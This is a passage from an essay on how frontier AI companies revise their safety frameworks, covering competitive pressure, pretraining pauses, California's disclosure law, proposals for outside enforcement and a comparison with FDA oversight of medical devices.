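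The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change and judge that the overall risk of severe harm won't meaningfully rise.

Still, forbidding revisions would be a mistake, because a rule can become misplaced just as a filter can. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were reaching thresholds that were hypothetical when it was written. Keeping the old text would have preserved the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. A company could get most of the benefit of revising its rules, with less temptation to weaken them for models already in development, by applying stricter rules at once and looser ones only to models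 it hasn't started training.

The competition argument also deserves some weight, because the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each lab might prefer that everyone slow down but loses ground if it slows alone. But if every company reasons this way, none of them keeps its triggers. Anthropic's conduct also suggests that the argument has limits. Nine months after warning about unilateral pauses, it delayed pretraining by six weeks on its own. A company can apparently withstand a delay of that length, even if it can't stop indefinitely.

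Laws can make it harder for companies to change their safety frameworks quietly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish these frameworks. Developers can still weaken the trigger for a safeguard, but if the change is material, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Act and the European Union's code of practice.

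Others want an outside authority to enforce the deadline. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Amodei has proposed letting the government block training or release when models pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland agrees the government should have that power, but expects constant disputes over what counts as safe enough, and would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research.

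Medical device makers already answer to an outside authority, the FDA. A company that finds its change control plan inconvenient can ask for a different one, but it can't adopt the new plan until the FDA agrees.
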